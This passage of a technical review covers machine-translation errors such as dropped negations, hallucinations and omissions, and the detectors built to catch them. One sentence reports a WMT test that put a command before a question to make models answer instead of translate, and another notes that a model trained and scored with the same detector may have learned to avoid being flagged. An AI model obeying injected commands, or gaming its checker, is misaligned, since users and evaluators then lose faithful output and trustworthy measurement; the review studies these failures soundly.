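| Lithuanian | Prefix on the verb | 164 | 11.0% |
| Russian | Separate word | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | Separate word | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | Separate negative verb | 185 | 2.7% |

In Turkish, the syllable that means "not" changes its form and sits inside the verb, between the stem and the endings for tense and person. Finnish uses a separate verb that even people who don't speak the language can easily recognise. Sennrich's results fit this pattern, since the system did worst when the negation was only a prefix. But with only five languages, other differences, such as the amount of training text, could explain the ranking.

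One Turkish sentence advised people not to run for office if they could not take criticism from voters. The best system kept the second negation but dropped the first, so its translation of the advice read "you're a candidate for state duty". In a Lithuanian report, a lawyer asked a court to overturn a not-guilty verdict, but in the translation the lawyer asked the court to lift a conviction. Most errors were less extreme, and Hossain and colleagues found few outright contradictions.

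Systems that ranked well overall did not always handle negation well. Of 13 Russian–English systems in 2019, the one ranked sixth overall came last on negated sentences, while the one ranked ninth came third. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because negated sentences make up only a small part of the test. BLEU was also a worse guide to quality on negated sentences. For Chinese–English, the correlation between BLEU's ranking of the systems and the human judges' ranking was 0.80 on sentences without negation and 0.47 on sentences with it.

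### How often negations disappear

*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* gives the most detailed breakdown of negation errors. It reports a manual check of how Transformers trained on 5.9 million English–German and 24.7 million English–Chinese sentence pairs translated each negation.

| | English–German | German–English | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.7% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 91.7% |
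| Negates the wrong part of the sentence | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Negation present but meaning wrong | 1.1% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Negation dropped | 2.5% | 0% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

In one example of a dropped negation, a Chinese sentence said that, unfortunately, a man called Murillo had found out the truth. The system translated the word for "fortunate" but not the "not" in front of it, and wrote "fortunately, Murillo knew that". If 29 per cent of sentences contain a negation, as in books, and a system drops the negation in 2.5 per cent of them, about one sentence in 140 will be missing a negation.

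The two language pairs are not strictly comparable. The German test sentences came from news and the Chinese ones from Sherlock Holmes stories, which may be harder to translate.

In 2015, Fancellu and Webber analysed a phrase-based system and found that its most frequent error was putting the negation in the wrong place. The neural systems hardly ever did this, and their most common error in three of the four translation directions was dropping the negation. This change is not surprising, because neural systems are much better at word order. But readers who see a misplaced "not" have some evidence that the source contained a negation, which they lose when it is dropped.

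### Why earlier studies disagreed

Studies of early neural systems reached conflicting conclusions. In 2016, Bentivogli and colleagues found that placing the German word *nicht* ("not") correctly was still a challenge. Two years later, a test by Bojar and colleagues found almost no negation errors in neural output.

The later test used only 130 negated English sentences, 61 for translation into Czech, 36 into German and 33 into Polish. The neural systems made two errors, both in Czech. A system with the English–German error rate in the table, 4.3 per cent, would translate 36 sentences without a mistake about one time in five. The 2021 researchers also applied a stricter standard, counting a negation as wrong if the system mistranslated what was being negated.

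The larger studies of German and English measured different things, but they all suggest that the systems made mistakes with a few negations in every hundred. The 2016 contest winner scored the version without the negation higher 7.3 per cent of the time, Hossain and colleagues found glaring errors in 7.5 per cent of negated German sentences, and the 2021 study found error rates of 4.3 and 5.2 per cent. Newer networks did better on Sennrich's own test, with the 2021 Transformer scoring up to eight percentage points higher than his simpler systems.

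### Where the negation is lost

A network might drop a negation because information about it never reaches the part that writes the translation. The 2021 researchers looked for signs of this in the attention weights. Negations that the system translated correctly had weights from 0.01 to 0.68, and most of the dropped ones fell within the same range. They then tried attention flow, which follows the weights through all the layers of the network, but its correlation with whether the system dropped the negation was never higher than 0.15.

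They concluded that the information does get through, and that coverage models, which adjust attention, may not be enough to prevent these errors. This is plausible, but attention flow only estimates how much one part of a network could draw on another. It does not show that the network still represented the word as a negation.

As a more direct test, the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise Chinese negation words from the translation network's internal states. It found 58 per cent of them using states from the part that reads the source, but only 36 per cent using states from the part that writes the translation. The researchers also compared the states for correctly and incorrectly translated negations, but they left out dropped negations, so the comparison cannot show whether the states still contained information about those negations.

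The researchers thought the training data might cause the errors. Human translators often express a negation positively, such as by turning "spare no expense" into "spend freely". About 17 per cent of the Chinese–English training pairs had a negation word on one side only, nearly always the Chinese. A network trained on such pairs could learn to leave out the Chinese "not" even when it has not rephrased the rest of the sentence. The 17 per cent figure is rough because it comes from a short list of words, and a check of 100 pairs found 30 in the wrong category. For example, the list counted the Chinese name for South Africa as a negation. The researchers suggested filtering out mismatched pairs but did not train a system without them.

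How a system divides words into tokens can also make it miss a negation. Some of the dropped negations were inside Chinese idioms that the system treated as single words. When the researchers split these idioms into separate characters, the system translated a few of the negations but still dropped others.

### Negation in rule-based systems

A rule-based system marks negation explicitly, so it is less likely to overlook a plain *nicht* that it has analysed correctly, but it can still misjudge how much of the sentence the negation applies to. "Do not take aspirin and ibuprofen" could forbid both drugs or only the combination. According to Hossain and colleagues, English allows both readings of "not X and Y", but Hungarian, Russian and Italian allow only the first. A system that kept the English structure when translating into Hungarian would forbid both drugs, even if the writer only meant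 to warn against combining them.

Neural systems face the same ambiguity. These studies were not designed to compare neural systems with rule-based ones, so they do not show which makes fewer negation errors overall.

### The diabetic mice

The negation studies all predate the widespread use of LLM translators, so their percentages may not apply to these models. But LLMs can still reverse the meaning of a sentence. *NiuTrans.LMT* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. The model wrote that the mice "have never had diabetes but were given the disease", which leaves out their recovery. The English is grammatical, although an attentive reader might notice the contradiction.

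The model was a version of Qwen3-4B, a general language model with four billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on human translations. Much of this data consisted of the same sentences in dozens of languages, so in training for translation into English, each English sentence was the correct output for dozens of different sources. Luo and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to reproduce familiar English sentences instead of translating the source. Earlier experiments had produced a similar fault by pairing a few English sentences with many unrelated sources, but the translations in this data were correct.

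Their experiments support this explanation. The table shows average COMET scores for translation from languages with plenty of training text.

| | Into English | Into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.87 | 85.44 |
| After training on all the examples | 83.82 | 73.60 |
| After training with 5% of the repeated examples into English and Chinese | 87.49 | 86.55 |

Replacing the repeated examples with different sentences also prevented the collapse, and models from other developers showed the same pattern. Luo and colleagues trained their released models on the reduced data, so the error about the mice is an example of the fault they were correcting. The scores do not show how many translations reversed the meaning, or whether the repetition caused this error.

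### Numbers, units, dates and names

Replacing one number with another in a twenty-word sentence lowers the BLEU score as much as replacing "receive" with "get". The surrounding words often don't reveal the error either. "Take two tablets" and "Take three tablets" are equally natural, so a reader has to check the source to know which is right.

One part of Sennrich's test automatically swaps two neighbouring letters in names that were missing from the training data, so that "Ensigns" becomes "Enisgns". Systems that wrote German in pieces of words gave the correct spelling a higher probability about 96 per cent of the time. Systems that wrote it letter by letter did so more than 98 per cent of the time, close to the estimated human level of 99. However, the letter-by-letter systems were worse at detecting a missing negation, with 88 to 89 per cent against 91.5 for the comparable system that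 used pieces of words. The names part of the test covers only spelling, so it would not reveal a system that replaced one country with another, as in Forcada's example of "Norway" for "Tunisia".

Numbers can change meaning even when a system copies them exactly. In German, *1,500 g* is one and a half grams, but an English reader would read it as fifteen hundred. The date 3/4/2026 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. SYSTRAN's labelled placeholders would carry such numbers into the translation intact, but the numbers would still need converting to the reader's format.

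Errors in units are at least as dangerous. In 2026 a medical translator, Carol Bereuter, told the BBC about an AI translation that had turned the Greek letter μ ("micro") into "milli". Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news report on the BBC's article, explains that this makes the dose a thousand times too high. The report does not identify the system or the languages, or mention any harm to a patient. Bereuter thought that improvements in AI had made such errors harder to find, because the text now sounds natural. "Milligram" is an ordinary word in a medical text, so a reader would have to know the usual dose or check the original to notice the error.

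A translation can also get the names right but the facts about the people wrong. In the same report, a legal translator describes a document containing the French formula *Madame X, épouse Y*, which identifies Mrs X as the wife of Y. The AI translated it to mean that X was marrying Y.

Realtid also reports that the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that publishes AI-assisted translations, studied 119 Wikipedia articles in ten language pairs. Its editors changed 27 per cent of the AI-generated text before publication, and three-quarters of their corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced. Between 5 and 6 per cent of the errors changed the meaning of the original. The association's founder, John Zimmerman, has an interest in showing that AI translation works, but he concluded that the articles could not be published without review.

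## Whether larger models are more faithful

The studies of negation tested networks built only to translate. Developers have since turned to general language models, which are usually much larger and trained on far more text. These models clearly translate better overall between widely used languages. It is harder to tell how much of the gain is in adequacy, because few tests have stayed the same from one generation of systems to the next.

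### One test suite over several years

The longest series comes from the German research centre DFKI, which kept extending the collection of difficult sentences that Burchardt and colleagues had used in 2017. In *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation*, Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues (2020) ran about 5,500 German sentences, covering 107 kinds of difficulty, through 11 systems. Hand-written rules marked most of the English output as right or wrong, and a linguist spent 45 hours judging the rest. The researchers also compared the best systems of three successive years on the same sentences.

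| Best system of | Average over categories | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| 2019 | 87.4% | 83.0% |
| 2020 | 88.0% | 85.1% |

The first average gives every category equal weight and shows a large gain in 2019. The second barely changes, because the 2018 system was already very good at verb tenses and moods. Both show little progress between 2019 and 2020.

Negation was the easiest category, with an average of 97.3 per cent correct. Idioms were among the hardest, and most systems translated only about a fifth of them correctly. Several of the published failures read well in English. "I have baked a cake" omits that the cake was for Tim, and "He liked to read novels" should say "novellas". But a translation can also fail in the suite for a missing comma, so the percentages do not measure adequacy alone. Avramidis and colleagues doubted that high scores meant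 a problem was solved, because the suite dated from 2017 and might have become too easy.

DFKI's 2024 run included language models, but it tested translation from English into German and Russian, so its results cannot extend the table. According to the summary in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), the language models did worse than the two best dedicated neural systems on a few difficulties in German, such as future tenses and punctuation. They were competitive in Russian, although GPT-4 did worse than several commercial neural systems. Some language models returned very wordy output, or none at all.

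### Contest results in 2024 and 2025

The main translation contest relies on bilingual annotators, many of them professional translators. They mark each error in a passage as minor or major, then score the passage from 0 to 100. For most language pairs they do not record whether an error concerns meaning or style, so scores can rise without the translations becoming more faithful to the source.

In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model from Anthropic, was among the winners in nine of 11 language pairs, more than any other system. The best English–Spanish output was close to flawless, losing an average of 0.12 points a passage on a scale where a minor error counts as one point. The best English–German system lost about 1.6 points a passage.

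Large-scale general training did not help every model equally. In English–Icelandic translation, Claude scored 81.9 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 41.0, although neither developer claimed to support Icelandic. GPT-4 scored 66.3 and a human translator scored 93.1.

The contest also hid one fault of language models, which is that they can add comments and explanations to a translation. The organisers told the models to put each translation inside a particular kind of quotation mark, and deleted anything outside the marks before the annotators saw it. The extra text did not count against the models, though an ordinary user would have received it.

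The organisers invited other researchers to find weaknesses under the motto "Help us break LLMs", and warned that serious flaws could occur in fluent text "surrounded by seemingly perfect content". Critics had said nearly the same about neural translation in 2016 and 2017. One test exploited a weakness that comes with a model's ability to follow instructions, by putting a command before a question that told the model to answer the question instead of translating it.

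By 2025 the WMT organisers thought that ordinary texts had become too easy. They selected the hardest news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts with a program that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model released in March 2025, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs, compared with seven of 11 the year before.

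For most passages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation. No system did so reliably, and even the best one for a language pair often scored below 90. In separate tests, systems still had trouble with non-standard spelling, specialist terms and complex sentences.

The error counts cannot show whether translation improved between the two contests, because the organisers, with good reason, made the test harder in 2025. In English–Icelandic, the average number of major errors per passage rose from 0.8 to 1.7, but the 2025 English passages were roughly three times as long, and many were chosen for their difficulty.

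### Sixteen million translations

These contests are also too small to measure rare failures. In 2024 the annotators judged about 650 passages for each system in most language pairs. If a model hallucinates once in 3,000 outputs, a sample of that size will usually contain no hallucinations.

Wu and colleagues used a much larger sample, some 16 million translations, to collect the 5,435 hallucinations in HalloMTBench, which they published in October 2025. They built it because leading language models hallucinated about 0 per cent of the time on the older test collections.

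The new failures came from four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max, which the paper dates to April 2025. Each model translated about 370,000 English texts into each of 11 languages. Some of the texts came from the 2024 contest's materials and most from a large web collection. The figure of one hallucination for every 3,000 outputs is not a true rate.

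The language models that screened the output may have missed many hallucinations. Wu and colleagues report that these judges agreed with human experts on 93.7 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the type. However, they measured this on the 5,435 verified hallucinations, which the same judges had helped to select. The test shows that the judges are consistent about cases they had already caught, but it provides little evidence about how many they missed.

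The judges also checked only for repeated words, text wrongly left untranslated, the wrong language, and specific facts that the source does not contain. They did not check for omissions. "Take the tablets with milk" would pass all four checks as a translation of the German warning, because it is in English, repeats nothing and adds no new fact. The figure of one in 3,000 therefore covers only certain conspicuous failures, and the rate of unfaithful translation must be higher.

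The rate also varied widely between languages. Portuguese had 1,025 cases, or about one in 1,400 outputs, while Chinese had 51, or about one in 29,000. By text length, the rate was highest, at about 0.24 per cent, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. Very short texts may give a model too little context, but people often type such texts into translation apps.

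### Failing a third of the time

Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the sentences in the collection. GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on 33.19 per cent of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) on 33.53 per cent and GPT-4o (November 2024) on 33.61 per cent. Seed-X-PPO, a seven-billion-parameter model that ByteDance released in July 2025, had the highest rate, 83.99 per cent. All the other models were below about 58 per cent.

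These failure rates come from sentences chosen because a leading model had already failed on them, so the rates are far higher than a user would see in everyday use. A model that fails on a third of the collection fails on about 1,800 sentences, or one in about 2,250 of the four million that Wu and colleagues started with. It would probably also fail on some sentences outside the collection, so its rate over all four million could be higher.

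The collection will age as its predecessors did. Future models may score close to zero on these sentences because they fail on different ones.

The results only weakly support the idea that larger models are more faithful. The large commercial models generally did better than the small open ones, but they also differed in their training data and methods. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper and presumably smaller version of GPT-4o, did just as well as GPT-4o. Size had a clearer effect within the M2M-100 family, though it made little difference in low-resource languages.

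### New ways to fail

Older networks also wrote in the wrong language at times, but in the new collection this was one of the two most common failures. It accounted for 69.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations and 66.8 per cent of Gemini's. Models tended to confuse similar languages. Models asked for Portuguese often wrote Spanish, and models asked for Japanese wrote Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese. They confused Korean with Chinese much less often.

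A Portuguese reader will recognise Spanish at once and may even understand it, but an English speaker who reads neither language will not recognise it when sending the message. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar failures in the 2025 contest, where some systems wrote partly or mostly Hindi when asked for Marathi. A few smaller language models, including CommandR7B and EuroLLM-9B, copied long stretches of the English source, sometimes mixed with proper translation.

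The other common failure was adding plausible details, such as the purchase of the television box on Tmall. These made up 68.8 per cent of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations. They are more dangerous than a switch of language because the rest of the sentence is right and the new detail fits it, so a reader of the Chinese has no reason to doubt the addition.

### Training against hallucinations

Developers can also use a model's hallucinations to train it. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, did this with ALMA-7B-R, a translator with seven billion parameters built on Meta's Llama 2. For each of five target languages, they took the following steps:

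1. The model translated between two and ten million English news sentences.
2. An automatic detector gave each translation a hallucination score. The detector rates similarity of meaning from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), and the hallucination score is 1 minus a fifth of that rating. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a hallucination.
3. For each hallucination, the model produced 40 new translations by sampling, and another program picked the one closest in meaning to the source.
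4. If the new translation scored below 0.5, it formed a training pair with the hallucination.

Hallucinations were so rare that ten million sentences yielded only 671 pairs for German. In a trial, the third step corrected 99.6 per cent of the hallucinations, so the model could nearly always improve on its first translation.

Leaving aside a scaling term, training then lowered this loss:

loss = −log p(good | x) − log σ(β × log(p(good | x) / p(bad | x)))

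Here x is the source, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The first part teaches the model to produce the good translation, and the second teaches it to prefer that translation to the hallucination. Both parts were necessary. With the second alone, the average rate rose to 3.556 per cent, almost entirely because of Russian. A model can learn this preference by making the hallucination less probable without making the good translation likely, which may be what happened.

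With both parts, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.127 to 0.005 per cent, or from about one sentence in 800 to one in 20,000. The model's general quality score fell by a point, but adding ordinary quality comparisons to the training recovered most of the loss. The hallucination rate also fell by 89 per cent for French, Italian and Spanish, which this training had not covered.

The improvement was smaller for less extreme errors, as Tang and colleagues found when they lowered the threshold.

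| Score that counts as a hallucination | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 0.127% | 0.005% | 96% |
| 0.45 or more | 0.340% | 0.044% | 87% |
| 0.40 or more | 1.067% | 0.271% | 75% |

Some of the translations flagged at the lowest threshold may not be hallucinations. But the pattern suggests that training was best at removing the most glaring failures. Depending on the language, between 58 and 86 per cent of the original hallucinations were repetitive, and a reader would have noticed those anyway.

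The same detector also selected the training examples and measured the result, so the model may partly have learned to avoid being flagged. A separate check for repeated phrases also found fewer hallucinations, though it could not detect invented content that read fluently. Native speakers confirmed that 97 per cent of the flagged Chinese translations and 87 per cent of the German ones had severe errors, but nobody measured how many such translations the detector missed. It would probably miss a dropped "not", because most of the sentence's content would still be there.

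Tang and colleagues describe LLM translators as more prone to hallucination than dedicated networks, but in their own tests NLLB-3.3B, a dedicated network from Meta, hallucinated on 1.743 per cent of the sentences, nearly 14 times as often as ALMA did before the extra training. Most of that gap comes from Chinese. In the other four languages together, NLLB hallucinated 3.6 times as often as ALMA. NLLB also covers 200 languages and ALMA only a few, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of general language-model training.

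Chinese had the highest hallucination rate of ALMA's five languages, at 0.46 per cent against 0.01 per cent for German, but the lowest of the 11 languages that Wu and colleagues tested. The models and the definitions of hallucination were different. A rate measured with one model and one detector is evidently a poor guide to the rate with others.

### What translators corrected

Translators revised every draft in the Open Knowledge Association's study of Wikipedia articles, so the study did not depend on a detector. *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post by the association's founder, reports that the study took place in late 2025 and covered 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours for each of the 119 articles. Of the corrections, 26 per cent dealt with weaknesses in the original articles, and the rest dealt with AI errors.

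The 5 to 6 per cent that altered the meaning is a share of the errors, not of the sentences or articles. The post does not give the total number of errors, so readers cannot convert this share into an error rate. It says that the models varied substantially but does not name them.

The study also counts only what the translators noticed. If a draft left out a clause and the translator didn't check it closely against the source, the omission went into the published article as unchanged text. The errors that translators missed were not always subtle. According to 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles*, the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the first few of the association's translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs that cited sources on unrelated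 subjects.

The founder acknowledges that some translators had clearly not read their own output. He attributes the most serious case to a translator who deliberately added material, not to a mistranslation. He also says that other editors flagged well under 1 per cent of the 10,000 published articles, but that low rate is reassuring only if editors compared many of the articles with their originals. Wikipedia's editors later restricted the association's translators, which suggests that they were not reassured.

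### Fewer failures, or less visible ones

This evidence suggests that larger models have almost solved the problems of complete detachment from the source and endless repetition when translating between widely used languages. They no longer fail on the sentences that caused earlier networks to fail, researchers need millions of translations to collect a few thousand new failures, and further training can remove most of those that remain.

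The other reading, that unfaithful translations have become rarer but also subtler and harder to sample, fits the smaller errors better. Annotators still found major errors in the output of strong systems in 2025, and Tang and colleagues' method worked less well on milder failures. No test has tracked omissions and lost negations in the same languages from the early neural systems to the language models of 2025. These errors have probably become less common, since overall quality has risen so much, but nobody has shown by how much.

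The question takes a lot of work to answer because failures are rare. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 3,000 passages, an annotator would have to check about 9,000. At the 22 seconds a passage that annotators averaged in the 2024 contest, this would take 55 hours. Comparing two models properly would require dozens of failures from each, and so well over a thousand hours. Researchers therefore use automatic detectors to select the passages that people check, so errors the detectors miss are not counted.

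## How well automatic methods detect unfaithful output

An automatic detector scores each translation, and the user sets a cut-off beyond which a translation is treated as suspect. Some detectors use internal information from the system that produced the translation, while others use only the source and the output and can therefore check any system.

### Two collections of real failures

Natural hallucinations are rare, so researchers at first tested detectors mostly on failures they had provoked. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) collected natural ones for *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained a German–English Transformer on two-thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs and used it to translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the rest. They ran ten detection methods on the output, and professional translators labelled 3,415 translations that at least one method had ranked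 among the most suspicious. Of these, 2,048 (60 per cent) were correct, 1,073 had lesser errors and 294 were hallucinations.

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 translation directions, including six between English and Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba. Its translations, 144 to 197 for each direction, came from a small version of NLLB-200. One professional translator marked the invented and omitted words, and a second checked the marking. An error counts as word-level if it affects one or two words, partial if it affects at least three, and full if it affects nearly all of them. A dropped "not" is therefore in the mildest class, word-level, even if it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

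Detectors are usually compared by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation without one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The HalOmi version also measures whether worse failures rank above milder ones. The German–English figures in the table come from *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022), which used the first collection. The HalOmi figures are averages over all 18 translation directions.

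| What the detector uses | German–English, all hallucinations | German–English, fully detached | HalOmi, hallucinations | HalOmi, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probability | 83.0% | 93.5% | 79% | 56% |
| Source contribution | 84.9% | 98.7% | 74% | 48% |
| Use of each source word | – | – | 58% | 77% |
| Attention pattern | – | – | 53% | 70% |
| Sentence embeddings (LaBSE) | 91.7% | 98.5% | 78% | 64% |
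| Entailment | 90.9% | 98.7% | 67% | 65% |
| Quality estimation (COMET-QE) | 70.2% | 66.1% | 75% | 59% |

Several methods detect fully detached German–English output almost perfectly, but none reaches 80 per cent in either HalOmi column. Most methods detect omissions less well than hallucinations.

Testing detection methods on deliberately induced errors can give a misleading ranking. The HalOmi researchers induced errors in NLLB by weakening the link between its output and the source. On these translations, source contribution detected hallucinations better than probability did, by 83 per cent to 72, but it did worse than probability on natural translations.

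### The model's own probability

The detector that needs the least computation uses probabilities that the system has already calculated. It measures the model's confidence by the translation's length-normalised log-probability. This score is −0.22 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, and −2.30 if it gives every token 0.1. The lower score suggests that the model was very uncertain how to translate the sentence.

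Guerreiro and colleagues found that this score detected hallucinations better than any other method that needed no human translation, and about as well as the version of COMET that compares the output with a human translation. Methods designed to detect hallucinations often did worse. One looked for repeated phrases and found 32 of the 86 repetitive outputs, with no false alarms. Another looked for identical translations of different sentences, but only ten of the 47 translations it flagged were hallucinations.

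Probability is a poor indicator of omissions, because a translation that skips a clause can consist entirely of probable words. A correct translation can also have a low probability if the source is very short or contains a rare name.

### Source contributions and attention

Voita and colleagues had found that networks relied less on the source when continuing a translation whose beginning was unrelated to it. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) points out that hallucinations a network produces unaided might behave differently. Dale and colleagues tested unaided hallucinations in the German–English collection. For every output word, they calculated how much of the evidence came from the source rather than from the translation so far, then averaged the results.

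This method worked well for fully detached hallucinations, which have nothing to do with the source. With the cut-off set to catch 90 per cent of them, 67 per cent of the flagged translations were correctly identified, compared with 31 per cent using probability. For all hallucinations together, the figure was 12.5 per cent, slightly below the 13.9 per cent for probability.

The averaging probably explains the difference. In a hypothetical 20-word translation, suppose 15 words have a source contribution of 0.7 and five hallucinated words have 0.3. The average is 0.6, which may look normal.

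The best method for detecting omissions in HalOmi measured how much each source word contributed to the translation. If many source words contributed little, the translation had probably left something out.

Attention patterns proved much less reliable. In the German–English collection, nearly all the translations for which most of the network's attention fell on the end of the source were correct, although researchers had believed this pattern indicated hallucination. A more elaborate detector, which compares the attention pattern with those of good translations, had done well on German–English but scored close to chance for hallucinations on HalOmi. In NLLB, about 75 per cent of the attention weight in most heads goes to the end-of-sentence token, and leaving that token out of the calculation hardly helped.

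### Comparing meaning across languages

A detector can use sentence embeddings to check whether the source and the translation have similar meanings. LaBSE, a model trained to match sentences with their translations, produces an embedding of each, and the detector computes the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near 1 means similar content, and a low one suggests a hallucination.

Entailment models estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. The detector runs the model in both directions and multiplies the two probabilities. Suppose a leaflet says that the tablets are white and round, and the translation says only that they are white. The model might give a probability of 0.95 that the translation follows from the source, but only 0.10 that the source follows from the translation. The product is low, at 0.095, which correctly signals a problem.

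Entailment and LaBSE both depend on models trained on enough text in the languages concerned. For detecting hallucinations and omissions together, entailment's AUC fell from 79 per cent for high-resource languages to 52 for low-resource ones, barely better than guessing. LaBSE's fell from 83 to 67. The AUC for the translation model's own probability for its output hardly changed, at 69 and 67 per cent, but users of commercial services generally can't see that probability.

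Five English–Spanish examples from HalOmi show how the methods disagree. In every column, a lower number is more suspicious.

| English source | Spanish translation | Probability score | Source contribution | Use of source words | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comment about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | Correct | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| "Kemet." | Correct | −2.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
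| "Jeez." | Correct ("My God") | −1.99 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Two sentences about a tomb discovered in 1922 | Second sentence missing | −0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| A fragment containing a date | Invented sentence about a social security bill | −2.40 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Probability ranks the correct "Kemet" translation as the most suspicious of the five translations and the one missing a whole sentence as the least. Embedding similarity detects the invented bill, but it also scores the correct translation of "Jeez" as worse than the incomplete one. Only the use of source words ranks the translation with the missing sentence as the most suspicious.

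Entailment-based methods should detect a dropped "not" more easily than embedding-based methods, because a sentence and its opposite contradict each other but share most of their content. The published averages are not enough to confirm this because they do not separate negation from other small errors.

### Trained quality estimators

COMET-QE, a quality estimator, missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations in the German–English collection, though it did well on ordinary errors. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that such models encounter too few translations this bad in training to learn how to score them.

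Training a detector to predict similarity of meaning can improve detection. BLASER 2.0-QE, which learns to do this from sentence embeddings, had the highest average score on HalOmi for hallucinations and omissions together, at 81 per cent. It scored 79 per cent for low-resource languages paired with English, but only 61 per cent for Yoruba–Spanish.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the M2PO training method, tested two newer estimators, CometKiwi-XXL and XCOMET-XXL, on HalOmi. They compared the scores with Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimates of the percentage of meaning preserved, which they called coverage. Both estimators identified very bad and very good translations. But when coverage was between 30 and 80 per cent, the scores did not rise reliably with it, and flawed translations often received high scores.

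The coverage figures are estimates by Gemini, a language model, so its errors may account for some of the disorder. The estimators did slightly better against the human labels. CometKiwi's average score was 64.3 for translations with no omission, 36.1 for partial omissions and 9.4 for full ones. The averages differed clearly, but the score for an individual translation was much less reliable.

When translating an English sentence about nearly 100 residents being evacuated from an area, a model left the word "evacuated" in English in its Chinese output. CometKiwi scored this translation 80, higher than the 74 it gave another model's complete Chinese translation. XCOMET gave both about 99.

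Wang and colleagues also calculated the average log-probability that a Gemma translation model gave to each HalOmi translation, and found that it rose steadily with coverage. NLLB had produced the translations, so the test measured their probability under a second model. That measure may be useful for detecting unfaithful output, but it does not establish their conclusion that a model's internal uncertainty shows even when its output is fluent, because it does not show whether NLLB was uncertain about the content it invented.

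### Tests of particular errors

An average over many kinds of error can hide a detector's failure on the most dangerous ones. In 2021 the Conference on Machine Translation therefore ran a quality estimation task on critical errors. Entrants had to decide, from the source and the translation alone, whether the translation contained one. The organisers defined five categories:

- toxic language added, removed or changed
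- a risk to health or safety
- a wrong or missing name
- a reversal of sentiment or negation
- a wrong number, date, time or unit

These categories depend on how an error changes the reader's understanding, whereas HalOmi's depend on how many words are affected. "Take the tablets with milk" would be a critical error in this task but only a word-level omission in HalOmi.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) gives a metric two translations, one correct and one with a particular error of meaning, and checks whether the correct one scores higher. It covers 68 kinds of error, from small changes in spelling to mistakes that require knowledge of the world to detect. *ACES* recommends that metrics give more weight to the source and rely less on wording shared with a human translation. It also recommends combining metrics with different strengths, which fits the HalOmi results, where the best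 method for detecting hallucinations was not the best for omissions.

### Language models as judges

A language model can be prompted to answer a question about a source text and its translation. Wang and colleagues tested their two judges on HalOmi, using GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness labels and Gemini's coverage estimates. The table shows how closely these and other methods agreed with HalOmi's human labels, where 100 is a perfect correlation. WSPAlign is a program that links words in the source to words in the translation.

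| Method | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 61.4 | 54.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| WSPAlign | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini labels | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini coverage | 76.7 | 71.7 |

The language models did best in both columns. GPT-4o-mini was also cheap, at about $9 for 160,000 judgements, but it correctly labelled only 64.6 per cent of the translations without omissions. Some of the remaining translations may have deserved a lower label for a different error, but such a judge could still raise a very large number of false alarms on ordinary text.

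It is also hard to tell what the judges miss. The accuracy figures for HalloMTBench's judges, for example, are based on hallucinations that those judges had helped to select.

### Finding what is missing

A single score for a whole sentence does not tell a reviewer where to look. Vamvas and Sennrich's method in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, called contrastive conditioning, looks for the omitted phrase:

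1. A grammar program divides the source into phrases.
2. The detector deletes one phrase at a time to make a set of shortened sources.
3. A translation model calculates the average log-probability of the existing translation, first with the full source and then with each shortened one. It need not be the model that wrote the translation.
4. If the translation becomes more probable when a phrase is gone, the detector reports that phrase as omitted.

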